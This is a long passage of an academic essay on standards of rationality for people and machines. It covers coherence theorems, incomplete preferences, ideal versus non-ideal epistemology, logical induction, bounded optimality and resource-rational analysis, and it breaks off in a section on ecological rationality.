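The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes two uses of money pumps. Philosophers often use them to argue that rationality requires coherent preferences, while AI safety researchers use them to predict that advanced machines will have such preferences. The universal view needs only the first claim. If advanced machines turned out to be incoherent, they could still be irrational for that reason, just as people can. (How coherent the preferences of current language models are is a question for experiments.)

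Thornley argues mainly against a claim common among AI safety researchers, that theorems show any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to choose a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book results concern degrees of belief and place no constraint on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

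Completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. In Thornley's example of a failure of completeness, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two identical pots of money would make them prefer that pot. If they still prefer neither after the dollar is added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and their preferences don't fit expected utility theory.

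There is a money pump for preferential gaps too. Suppose the person has the egg and a dollar. They might swap these for the album, because they don't prefer either, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. But their preferences don't force them to make both swaps. Thornley suggests they can block the pump by never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against any of their preferences, because they never preferred the egg to the album.

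Thornley shows that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z). An agent with circular preferences fails the last condition, so the policy may conflict with its preferences.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Thornley's essay that every theorem has assumptions, and that an informal summary need not list them all. Shah also proved a small theorem to show that coherence theorems do exist. If an agent puts a price on every possible change from one state of the world to another, and nobody can pump money out of it, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only circular preferences, whereas the disputed claim was that agents must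 act like expected-utility maximisers to avoid dominated strategies. An agent that puts a price on every change already has complete preferences, so the theorem can't show that agents need them. Shah then agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but found that definition odd. They also agreed that coherence arguments can't by themselves show that an AI will have goals.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better, even by its original preferences, if it commits itself to more complete ones. Suppose an agent has an egg and refuses to swap it for an album because it has no preference between them. It then misses a later chance to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Completing its preferences would prevent this loss, but so would looking ahead. The loss comes from the agent's habit of keeping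 what it has whenever it lacks a preference, and it can drop that habit without completing its preferences.

Thornley's policy may also make an agent act as if its preferences were more complete than they are. Once the person has given up the egg and the dollar for the album, they act as if the album were at least as valuable as the other two together. After enough choices, an observer might be unable to tell them from an expected-utility maximiser. But their apparent ranking would depend on which offers happened to come first, so the policy doesn't show that they were irrational before they had a ranking.

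A commenter on the same essay wanted a more compelling case against completeness itself. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) provide part of that case in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. They point out that incomplete preferences are everywhere in ordinary life, yet under orthodox decision theory, people who have them are irrational and get no advice. They would rather revise the theory. There may also be reasons to build machines with incomplete preferences. For example, a machine with no preference between running for a long time and running for a short time would have less reason to resist being switched off.

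The ban on circular preferences therefore has much better support than expected utility theory as a whole. Completeness is doubtful, and Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the theory's other conditions, including full transitivity, assume completeness. A universal standard could still forbid circular preferences and probabilities that guarantee a loss, while letting agents have no preference between the egg and the album.

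### One ranking, different limits

People can't meet even this reduced standard across all their beliefs at once, so someone who holds the universal view has to explain why we still call some people rational. Jennifer Carr does so in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2021). Ideal epistemologists study what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe. Non-ideal epistemologists study norms that most people can satisfy much of the time. Carr argues that both groups use the same "ought" and the same ranking of states from better to worse, but take different facts as given.

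Carr's account draws on a standard theory of the word "ought" by the linguist Angelika Kratzer. In this theory, what someone ought to do depends on a ranking of possibilities and on a set of fixed circumstances, which rule some possibilities out. They ought to do whatever they do in all of the highest-ranked possibilities that remain. In Carr's example, Kerry's library books are due by 6:00 p.m., so she ought to return them by then. But given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The library's ranking is the same for both claims, but only the second takes Kerry's location as fixed, so both are true even though they sound incompatible.

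Carr treats belief in the same way. People ought never to forget any of their evidence, but if they have forgotten some, they ought to have beliefs that fit what they remember. The first claim belongs to ideal epistemology and the second to non-ideal epistemology. The idea extends easily to machines. Forgetting can't excuse a program that stores all its evidence, but the program may have too little time to work out what follows from that evidence. We can then hold that limit fixed and ask what the program should conclude.

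Carr uses this account to answer three charges against ideal standards. The first is that ideal standards change the subject: we ordinarily call many people rational, but nobody meets the ideal standards, so ideal epistemologists seem to mean something else by "rational". Carr replies that both uses of the word rely on the same ranking and differ only in which circumstances they hold fixed. Similarly, someone who says Kerry should have returned her library books on time and someone who tells her to return them tomorrow are both talking about the library's rules.

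The second charge is that nobody can meet ideal standards, and "ought" implies "can". Carr replies that "can" is extremely flexible. In one sense she can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, since her skeleton allows it and she would only need a few years of stretching. In another sense she can't, because she couldn't do it today. The "can" that goes with an ideal "ought" is very weak, and may mean little more than that the thing is possible at all. Even ordinary judgments sometimes hold a person to a standard that person can't meet. Most of us call it irrational when people with somatoparaphrenia believe that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, even though the belief is a delusion that proof doesn't dispel.

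Carr argues that it makes no sense for an ideal standard to require knowledge of every truth, though this requirement might seem to follow if ability matters so little. Suppose a coin landed heads and Ann is uncertain whether it did. To believe every truth, she would have to believe both that the coin landed heads and that she is uncertain whether it did. But once she believed that it landed heads, she would no longer be uncertain, so her second belief would be false.

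The third charge is that ideal standards are pointless because they condemn careful thinkers along with conspiracy theorists. Carr replies that people who break one rule can still be bound by others that tell them what to do next. A library can require people to return books on time, to pay a fine if they don't, and to answer calls from the collections agency if they don't pay. Similarly, someone who can't remember all their evidence should still use what they remember.

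Carr takes a sharper form of the objection from the economist Amartya Sen. A hiker can compare two mountains in front of her without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. The objection is that we likewise don't need to study perfect rationality if everyone falls short of it. Carr answers that only the standard of perfect rationality is free of convention. A convention, in her sense, is a regularity that helps people coordinate, where a different one would have worked equally well, such as driving on the right rather than the left.

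Carr illustrates the role of convention with a character called Fictional Lagrange. The real Lagrange proved that every natural number is the sum of four squares. Fictional Lagrange jumps straight to this conclusion from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The inference can't lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it a lucky guess and say he has no right to his belief. Carr's explanation, which draws on work by Sinan Dogramaci, is that we judge one another's reasoning in order to learn from people we can trust. This requires a shared set of rules, small enough for everyone to use and check. Many such sets would work equally well, so our choice of one is partly arbitrary. An ideal reasoner doesn't have to choose, because it can use every valid rule. Carr argues that which limits we hold fixed also depends on convention or context.

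Carr doesn't discuss machines, but her argument suggests that the lower part of our ranking should not automatically apply to them. A group of programs that could check long proofs in an instant would have little reason to forbid Fictional Lagrange's leap. The top of the ranking would still apply to them, since Carr thinks we can measure even our pets against it. But every actual machine falls short of the top, so they would all fail a pass-or-fail test against it.

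A natural way to grade agents against an ideal is to measure how far each one is from it. Carr mentions proposals, including one by the philosopher Julia Staffel, that compare an agent's degrees of belief with ideal ones. One agent counts as more rational than another if all its probabilities are at least as close to the ideal ones and some are closer. This scale doesn't depend on convention. Carr thinks it fails to describe how we judge one another, since we criticise Fictional Lagrange for a belief that is exactly right. But she allows that it might be a scale we should adopt. It would suit machines well on problems where the examiner can work out the ideal answer.

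### Coherence without logical omniscience

The classical ideal includes logical omniscience, which means certainty about every logical and mathematical truth. This follows from the laws of probability, which require a claim to be at least as probable as any claim that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that the digit is a 7, in the logician's sense of "implies", because any claim implies every mathematical truth. A perfectly coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. Dutch book arguments lead to the same requirement, since a bookmaker who has looked up the digit can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who gives a 10% probability to its being a 7.

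One reason to drop the requirement of logical omniscience does not depend on human limitations. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice between a certain payment of 0.5 and a second option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain payment, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know what its program would choose. If it knew it would take the certain payment, the second option would be worth 1, so the second option would be better. If it knew it would take the second option, that option would be worth 0, so the certain payment would be better. No agent that chooses deterministically, however powerful, can both know its choice in this case and make the best choice given that knowledge.

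In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) propose a weaker requirement. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. For every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, there is a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means that the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 50%. The reasoner revises its prices every day as a slow process of deduction proves more theorems. Traders can buy and sell at these prices, and a trader exploits the market, roughly speaking, if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit its market. "Efficiently" means that the time needed to work out the trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of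 n.

Suppose there is no efficient way to predict late digits of π, and the reasoner charges 5 cents for every share in a sentence of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7". About one in ten of these sentences is true, so the shares are worth 10 cents on average. A trader could make unlimited profits by continuing to buy them while limiting how much it had at stake. At 15 cents, it could profit by selling them. To satisfy the criterion, the reasoner's prices must therefore approach 10 cents for large n. This supports the usual verdict that Savage's bettor is reasonable to treat all ten digits as equally likely, without assuming anything about human beings. If a fast way to predict the digits did exist, some trader would use it, and a reasoner that stayed at 10 cents would violate the criterion.

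Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can satisfy the criterion. For any trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and sets prices that this supertrader can't exploit. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion learns many patterns in mathematics long before it can prove the individual cases.

However, the reasoner is fully coherent only in the limit, as time goes to infinity. There it gives every theorem a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0, and it always makes a claim at least as probable as anything that implies it. A reasoner that is coherent in the limit could still make serious mistakes along the way, such as being certain, until a program finishes, both that it will output 0 and that it will output 1. This reasoner also learns to avoid such mistakes across whole families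 of similar claims, but with no useful guarantee about how soon. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

"Logical Induction" also proves that a market that satisfies the logical induction criterion still satisfies it after any change to its prices on a finite number of days. A machine could therefore give absurd answers for a thousand years and still meet the standard, as long as it improved afterwards. The criterion applies to both machines and people, but no finite test can show that either has violated it, so it can't be used directly to grade them.

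Oesterheld and colleagues extend this approach from beliefs to choices. In one of their examples, an agent chooses between a certain 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. Under orthodox theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which is probably impossible in practice, and choose accordingly. Most people would say it should take the 0.6. Their theory of bounded inductive rationality explains why, for an agent that faces a long series of such choices.

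In each round the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which specifies an option to choose and predicts its reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must justify rejecting it by repeatedly choosing the options it specifies and finding that the rewards fall further and further short of its predictions.

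The certain payment may also vary from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends taking it and promises exactly that amount. The agent always receives what was promised, so it can't keep rejecting this hypothesis, and its estimates must eventually be at least as high as the certain payment. Another hypothesis always recommends betting on the digit and promises slightly less than 0.5. If the digits are unpredictable for this agent, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. In the long run, its estimates must therefore be at least 0.5 or the certain payment, whichever is higher. Because the agent can't keep overestimating, it has to earn that much. It can do so only by taking the certain payment almost every time it is above 0.5 and betting almost every time it is below.

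The theory also handles the choice that a logically omniscient agent cannot handle. A hypothesis that recommends the certain payment and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct, so the agent learns to take the payment almost every time. More generally, if an option guarantees some reward and the agent can efficiently recognise that option, the agent will eventually earn at least that much on average. This protects it in the long run against schemes that extract money from it, but it might lose a lot while learning. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could tell agents how to make the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

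These conditions make no reference to human abilities. Oesterheld and colleagues note that research on bounded rationality often measures cognitive capacity in ways that suit people, even though dividing 1 by 17 is hard for most humans and trivial for a computer. Their own theory instead requires a choice of which hypotheses the agent has to consider. These could be every program of up to 8 megabytes, for example, or every hypothesis that a computer can evaluate within a given time. With a time limit, the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it has to consider. The standard therefore has the same form for every agent, but a data centre can meet a more demanding version of it than a phone can.

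## The view that each agent is judged by its own resources

If a data centre should meet a more demanding standard than a phone, we could judge every agent by what it can do with its own resources. This view still allows for limits, but they are the limits of the individual agent rather than those of a species. Cherniak likewise defined what is feasible relative to the particular creature.

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that "ought" implies "can" for thinking as well as for physical action. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, he argues that the resources an action uses, such as time and energy, also matter. People can walk from Oxford to London, but it may be irrational to do so when there is a train. Likewise, a calculation within someone's powers may be irrational if it takes time away from something more useful. Abilities and the resources a task requires vary from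 person to person. Having more money may make it reasonable to buy champagne instead of water, and being able to think longer and harder may make it reasonable to do so before reaching a judgment. On this view, even humans should not be judged by the standard of a typical human.

Thorstad also answers Carr's charge that any standard below the ideal rests partly on convention. We could ask which way of thinking would make an agent's beliefs as accurate or as coherent as possible given its limits, and the answer would not depend on what any group had agreed. This reply addresses the rules of thinking, but someone still has to decide which limits to take as given.

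### Four ideas of a rational machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four ideas of what makes a machine rational. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. Working out that action takes time, and the situation can change in the meantime. An essay published by Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car, where deciding to pull the person away is of little use if the decision takes more than a few seconds. Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

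An agent with calculative rationality eventually finds the choice that would have been best when it began to think. For example, a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock.

Metalevel rationality takes into account the time and computation that thinking uses. For each decision, the agent carries out the best possible combination of calculations and action. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed something similar in 1971 under the name "type II rationality". But working out which calculations are worth doing is itself a calculation, often harder than the original problem.

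Russell and Subramanian prefer bounded optimality, which is a property of programs rather than of single actions or single episodes of thought. Let M be a machine, L the set of all programs that M can run, and E the range of environments it may face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments. A bounded-optimal program is then

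l* = the program l in L for which V(l, M, E) is highest.

A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 programs. Only a tiny fraction of them play legal chess, but because the number is finite, at least one must have the best expected results in a tournament. It is therefore always possible to meet the standard, though Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot say which program does.

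The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine. One of their examples is a machine that sorts mail and has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three methods of reading, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it always has eight seconds, it should use the slowest method and earn 0.7. Suppose instead that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and that the machine can act on its best answer so far when the letter arrives. The slowest method then finishes in time only 30% of the time, so it earns 0.21 on average. The machine does better if it runs the two-second method and then the five-second one. There is a 50% chance that the letter arrives when only the first method has finished, and a 30% chance that it arrives after both have, so the machine earns 0.5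 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. No other sequence of these methods earns more.

Limits can also change how it is rational to treat others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If unlimited reasoners play a fixed number of rounds, the only stable outcome is betrayal in every round. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman that players with limited enough memory can settle into almost complete cooperation. Roughly speaking, they don't have enough memory to count the rounds, so they can't plan a betrayal for the end.

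Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. The function defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it or even think. The standard is therefore easy to apply to machines, and it resembles Pollock's idea of rationality as a solution to a design problem. But a mail sorter with a bad program fails the standard, although most people would blame the designer and hesitate to call the sorter irrational. Bounded optimality measures how good a design is for a given purpose, and a further argument is needed to show that a badly designed agent is itself at fault.

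### How much thinking is worth its cost?

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve a decision, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. Suppose an agent has to choose between two options, one worth 10 and the other worth nothing. Before choosing, it can draw samples, which might be simulations, measurements or opinions. Each sample independently points to the better option with a probability of 0.7, and the agent goes with the majority. If it breaks ties by tossing a coin, an even number of samples gives it no better chance of choosing correctly than one sample fewer, so only odd numbers matter. The table gives the agent's expected payoff after subtracting the value of the resources used for sampling.

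| Samples | Chance of choosing correctly | Net payoff at 0.5 per sample | Net payoff at 0.05 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin toss) | 50.0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 6.50 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 6.34 | 7.69 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 5.87 | 8.12 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 4.51 | 8.56 |
| 15 | 95.0% | 2.00 | 8.75 |
| 21 | 97.4% | −0.76 | 8.69 |

An agent that pays 0.5 per sample should stop after one, because two more would cost 1 and raise its expected winnings by only 0.84. An agent that pays 0.05 should take 15, because the next two would raise its expected winnings by slightly less than the 0.10 they cost.

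If the agents swapped rules, both would do worse. The cheap sampler would take only one sample and get 6.95, which is 1.80 less than with its own rule. The costly sampler would take 15 and get 2.00, much less than it would get by tossing a coin. Both agents should follow the same principle of choosing the number of samples that leaves them with the most after costs, but the rule this principle gives one agent is bad for the other. Likewise, a human habit of deciding on slight evidence might be right for a brain but wrong for a machine that can gather more evidence with almost no effort.

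The same reasoning applies to language models whose users can choose how much computing time to buy. Such a model has no single level of ability, but each additional token has a price, and a price is enough to work out when further thought stops being worthwhile. (Whether developers can train models to stop at the right point is an empirical matter.)

A bounded-optimal agent does not necessarily make better decisions than other agents. The costly sampler that stops after one sample gets 6.50, which is the best it can do. A cheap sampler that takes nine samples gets 8.56, although it could do better. The cheap sampler is the better choice, even though only the costly one is bounded-optimal. The standard can therefore show how much an agent wastes, but it can't by itself rank agents with different resources by how well they decide.

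### From machines to people

Bounded optimality began as an idea about computers, and cognitive scientists then applied it to people. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call a way of thinking resource-rational if it has the highest expected utility of all those the person's brain can carry out, after subtracting for the time and mental effort each one takes. To study a mental ability, they first describe the problem it solves. Then they make assumptions about which basic operations the mind can use and how much time and effort each takes, and work out the best method that uses only those operations. They compare this method with what people do, and revise their assumptions if the two do not match. *The rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) covers the approach at book length.

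One of this view's main successes is its explanation of anchoring, people's tendency to give numerical estimates that are too close to whatever number they had in mind beforehand. *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* (Lieder, 2020) describes a model in which people start from that number and adjust it repeatedly. In a simulation, the starting point no longer made any difference after 250 adjustments. But each adjustment takes time, and the number of adjustments that best balances time against error is too small to remove all of the bias. The model predicts more anchoring when the penalty for taking time is higher and less when the penalty for mistakes is higher, and two experiments confirmed both predictions. By the same reasoning, a lasting bias would usually be a fault in a machine that could make 250 adjustments in a fraction of a second.

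People's tendency to overestimate how often extreme events happen has a similar explanation. Lieder shows that someone who can imagine only a few possible outcomes of a choice should imagine each one in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its utility lies from the average. If they imagined only the most likely outcomes, they could miss a rare disaster that might matter more than all the rest. Suppose an outcome with a 1% chance is 100 units from the average, while the others, with a 99% chance in total, are all 1 unit away. The products are 1 and 0.99, so about half of the outcomes the person imagines should be the 1% case. They can then correct for having imagined it so often, but the correction is imperfect when they have imagined only a few outcomes.

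People can still fall short of the standard set by resource-rational analysis. Lieder and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best strategy in a game where people choose between several bets and pay for each payoff they look at. The program found a strategy new to researchers. In one version of the game, the highest possible payoff was $0.25, each look cost the equivalent of $0.01, and one outcome was much more likely than the others. The best strategy in that version was to look only at what each bet paid for the likeliest outcome, and to take the first bet that paid about $0.16 or more. People often used this strategy in environments where it was best. Averaged over the environments tested, however, their decisions were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

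*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* reports a much larger experiment of this kind, with over 2,300 participants. The paper also describes how the automatic method rediscovered two classic strategies, one that relies on the most important consideration and one that weighs all of them. Which strategy is better depends on the details of the game.

People can fall short of the standard by thinking too much, though critics of human reasoning usually accuse them of thinking too little. In tasks such as judging whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, the best policy is to gather evidence until one answer is far enough ahead. Lieder and Griffiths cite a study that compared people with this policy and found that they gather too much evidence before deciding.

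### Deciding how to decide

Savage, who raised the problem of betting on a remote digit of π, wondered whether decision theory could account for the effort of thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his suspicion that this would "entail paradox", which he said he could not demonstrate.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes one way it might. Suppose you are deciding how much to save for retirement this year. Thinking about it takes effort, so you should first choose a sensible way to think about it. But that choice also takes effort, so you should first decide how to make it, and so on. If there is no last step, it is unclear what problem you are facing or whether it has a rational solution. The later steps also soon take more effort than their possible benefits could justify.

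Some economists have tried to follow the regress to its end. They prove that after enough steps, typically uncountably many, the problem stops changing, and they take the rational choice to be the best option in this final problem. Thorstad doubts that such a problem has much to do with the one a limited agent faces when deciding how much to save.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by leaving the choice of program to the designer. In the sampling example, an agent that uses few resources per sample and takes one sample by default would gain 1.80 per decision by switching to 15. It should therefore calculate the best number only if doing so would reduce its payoff by less than 1.80, but it can't know the gain until it has done the calculation. It also can't safely judge each sample separately. After one sample, a second can only confirm the first or produce a tie, so it has no value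 by itself, and an agent that looked one step ahead would stop there. A designer who expects the agent to face a thousand such decisions can do the calculation once and write the number 15 into the program, so that the agent never has to decide how many samples to take.

Lieder and Griffiths give a similar answer for people. They argue that people already have good ways to make most decisions, through evolution, childhood development and learning, so they can usually rely on a simple rule without having to discover it on the spot. Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford question this in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. They argue that a learner can't recognise the best way of thinking for an environment without knowing how often different things happen there, and no finite amount of experience settles that with certainty. Lieder and Griffiths partly allow for this, because one version of their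 definition requires only the best strategy given the information available so far. They also accept that evolution and learning have limits, so people's strategies will not be perfect.

The regress is therefore a more serious problem for bounded optimality as advice to agents than as a standard for evaluating them. Taking fifteen samples can be the best policy for an agent even if it could never have worked that out. As advice, the principle faces Morton's objection to Pollock that allowing for one's own limits can itself take too much thought.

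Designers also have limited time. Russell and Subramanian could prove that their programs were bounded-optimal only for very simple agents, so they proposed a weaker test called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program passes if speeding up its machine by some fixed factor, such as four, would make its worst results at least as good as any other program's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. This lets programmers ignore small inefficiencies, as computer scientists usually do when they compare algorithms.

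A single program can even pass the test under many kinds of time pressure, if it has a little help in knowing when to stop. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, then eight, and keeps the best answer so far. Running all these programs takes extra time, but in Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting simulations, this program on a machine four times as fast sorted more letters, and sorted them more accurately, than programs designed for each particular arrival rate. The test means little, however, if the required speedup is enormous, because a program that needed a computer a billion times faster would pass and still be useless.

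### When good thinking leads to a bad choice

Thorstad's other paradox is that a rational method can seem to lead to an irrational choice. A traveller looking for a hotel room near a conference decides to take the first one that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. This is a reasonable way to save time. But she passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one at the top of her price range. She had good reason to prefer the cheaper room, and would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out.

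The economist Frank Knight accepted this conclusion in 1921, writing that it is rational to be irrational "where deliberation and estimation cost more than they are worth". Simon avoided the apparent contradiction by calling behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On that account, the traveller's booking is rational because she searched in a rational way.

Thorstad objects that this approach forces us to give the same verdict on an action, the thinking behind it and the person's control of that thinking. In his example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Their reasoning has gone wrong, yet there is evidence that they are aware they may be wrong, so the fault need not lie in how they monitor their thinking. Thorstad's solution, level separation,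 lets us assess each level separately. In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* he describes a reading on which a belief may be irrational even though the inquiry that led to it was fully rational.

Judging a choice separately from the program that made it is also useful for machines. If a booking program chose the worse room, its user would have a legitimate complaint, but its developer might be right to leave the program alone, because a program that compared every room in full might cost more to run than it saved. Bounded optimality is a standard only for the program, so one absurd answer does not show that the program is badly designed. An examiner has to look at its results over the whole range of cases it is meant to handle.

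### Which programs could the agent have run?

We can make any agent look rational by counting enough of its features as limits. Bounded optimality compares the program an agent runs with the others it could have run. If the program itself counts as a fixed feature of the agent, there is nothing to compare it with, so every agent is optimal. Someone who gives the usual answer to the Linda problem could claim that they can only judge by resemblance, and even a thermostat stuck at ten degrees would count as optimal.

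Lieder and Griffiths reply that only actual limits count. To show that people are resource-rational, researchers have to measure how fast people think or how much they can remember, and show that people's methods are the best ones for those limits. Lieder and Griffiths note that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four. But they allow researchers to revise their assumptions about limits when people's behaviour doesn't fit, though they warn that careless revision could make irrational behaviour look optimal.

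Several commentators on the article press this point. Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that the limit is time in one study, memory in another and attention in a third, so researchers can always find one that fits. They propose using a single limit in every case, the amount of information a system can carry, which engineers already measure in machines. The philosopher Matteo Colombo asks why resource-rationality should be a requirement of rationality, and what would count as violating it. Lieder and Griffiths had called it a more realistic normative standard, but had also said that they did not design it as a new standard for assessing people's judgments. In their response to the commentaries, they describe resource-rational analysis as a methodological advance. Colombo's worry matters because using the analysis to explain behaviour conflicts with using it to judge behaviour.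 When behaviour differs from the predicted optimum, a researcher trying to explain it has reason to revise the assumed limits, but counting the difference as an error requires holding those limits fixed.

Some errors are hard to blame on limited resources. In another of the commentaries, Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read a fake news report. It said archaeologists had found letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that this was false. Participants who accepted the report came to hold their original belief more strongly. Limited time or memory might explain why someone fails to respond to evidence, but not why they respond in the wrong direction. The standard therefore doesn't excuse every error, so long as researchers identify the limits before they look at the errors.

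Ordinary computers ought to be easier to assess than people, because engineers know exactly how much memory they have and how fast they run. The line between the machine and its program is also fairly clear. In a neural network it is less so. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts automatically, and there are several candidates for the set of programs it could have run:

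- Every program that its hardware could run. A data centre that runs a language model could run a dedicated chess program instead, so at chess the language model would be far from optimal.
- Every possible setting of the network's weights. Nobody knows how good the best setting is.
- The settings that training could have reached with the data and computing power available. The verdict is then partly about the developers' choices and their luck.
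- Everything the finished network could do with its present weights, given different instructions or more time to reason.
- Only what it in fact does. It is then optimal by definition.

Russell and Subramanian show how to handle learned programs in a simple case. Their machine learns decision methods from examples and then chooses the order in which to run them. It can fall short of the optimum by learning methods that are not the best available or by misjudging how good its methods are. They prove that with enough examples, both shortfalls are very likely to be small. But the proof assumes that the designer has specified the set of methods the machine can learn, and that a learning procedure reliably finds nearly the best of them. Developers of large language models have no comparable guarantee.

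Even in the sampling example, the optimal rule depends on which programs we allow. For the agent with the smaller penalty per sample, the best fixed number of samples is 15. If it can also keep a running count and stop early, it does better to continue until one option is five samples ahead. It then takes about 12 samples on average, chooses correctly 98.6% of the time and raises its payoff from 8.75 to 9.25. With the same ability, the agent with the larger penalty should stop at a lead of two, which raises its payoff from 6.50 to 6.72.

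This comparison also suggests a way to criticise a network without knowing the best program it could run. We can show that an agent falls short by finding one better program that it could have run with the same resources. For example, if a language model solves more problems with the same weights and number of tokens when instructed to check its work, then its usual way of working was not the best it could do.

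## The view that rationality is fit between an agent and its surroundings

The best program for Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter depended partly on when the letters arrived. Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the agent's computing power and the structure of its task. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd concentrate on the structure of the task. They defend ecological rationality, the view that a way of deciding is rational when it fits the environment where the agent uses it.

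In resource-rational analysis, a shortcut usually gives up some accuracy to save time and effort. Gigerenzer and Todd hold that in the right environment a shortcut can be more accurate than a method that uses all the available information. Such a shortcut would be the better method even if thinking took no time or effort.

### A rule that ignores most of the evidence

Their best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They know some facts that tend to go with size, called cues, such as whether a city is the capital, has a football team in the top league or has a university. They then proceed as follows:

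1. Rank the cues by how often each one points to the larger city when only one of the two cities has it.
2. Check the highest-ranked cue. If only one city has it, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next cue. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

If neither city is the capital and only the first has a top football team, the person chooses the first without considering whether the second has a university, airport or trade fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links such rules to preferences that treat one thing as infinitely more important than another, which conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixtures of gambles.

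Whether the rule works depends on the cities. Suppose four cues add 800,000, 400,000, 200,000 and 100,000 inhabitants to a city's population. Each cue outweighs all the lower ones combined, so take-the-best always gives the same answer as adding up all the cues. But suppose three cues add 400,000, 300,000 and 300,000. A city with only the first cue gains 400,000 inhabitants and a city with the other two gains 600,000, so take-the-best picks the smaller city.

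So far the rule has at most equalled the full calculation, but it can do better when people have to learn the importance of each cue from a few examples. The average squared error of an estimate is its bias squared plus its variance. Bias is how far the method's average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much its answers vary with the examples it gets.

A baker wants to know how many loaves she sells on an average Saturday. Her true averages are 102 on Saturdays and 98 on Sundays, but daily sales vary around them with a standard deviation of 10. She could average only her past Saturdays, which gives an unbiased estimate. Or she could ignore the difference between the days and average all her past Saturdays and Sundays together, which introduces a bias of 2 loaves but doubles her data.

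| Weeks of records | Error using Saturdays only | Error using both days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25.0 | 16.5 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
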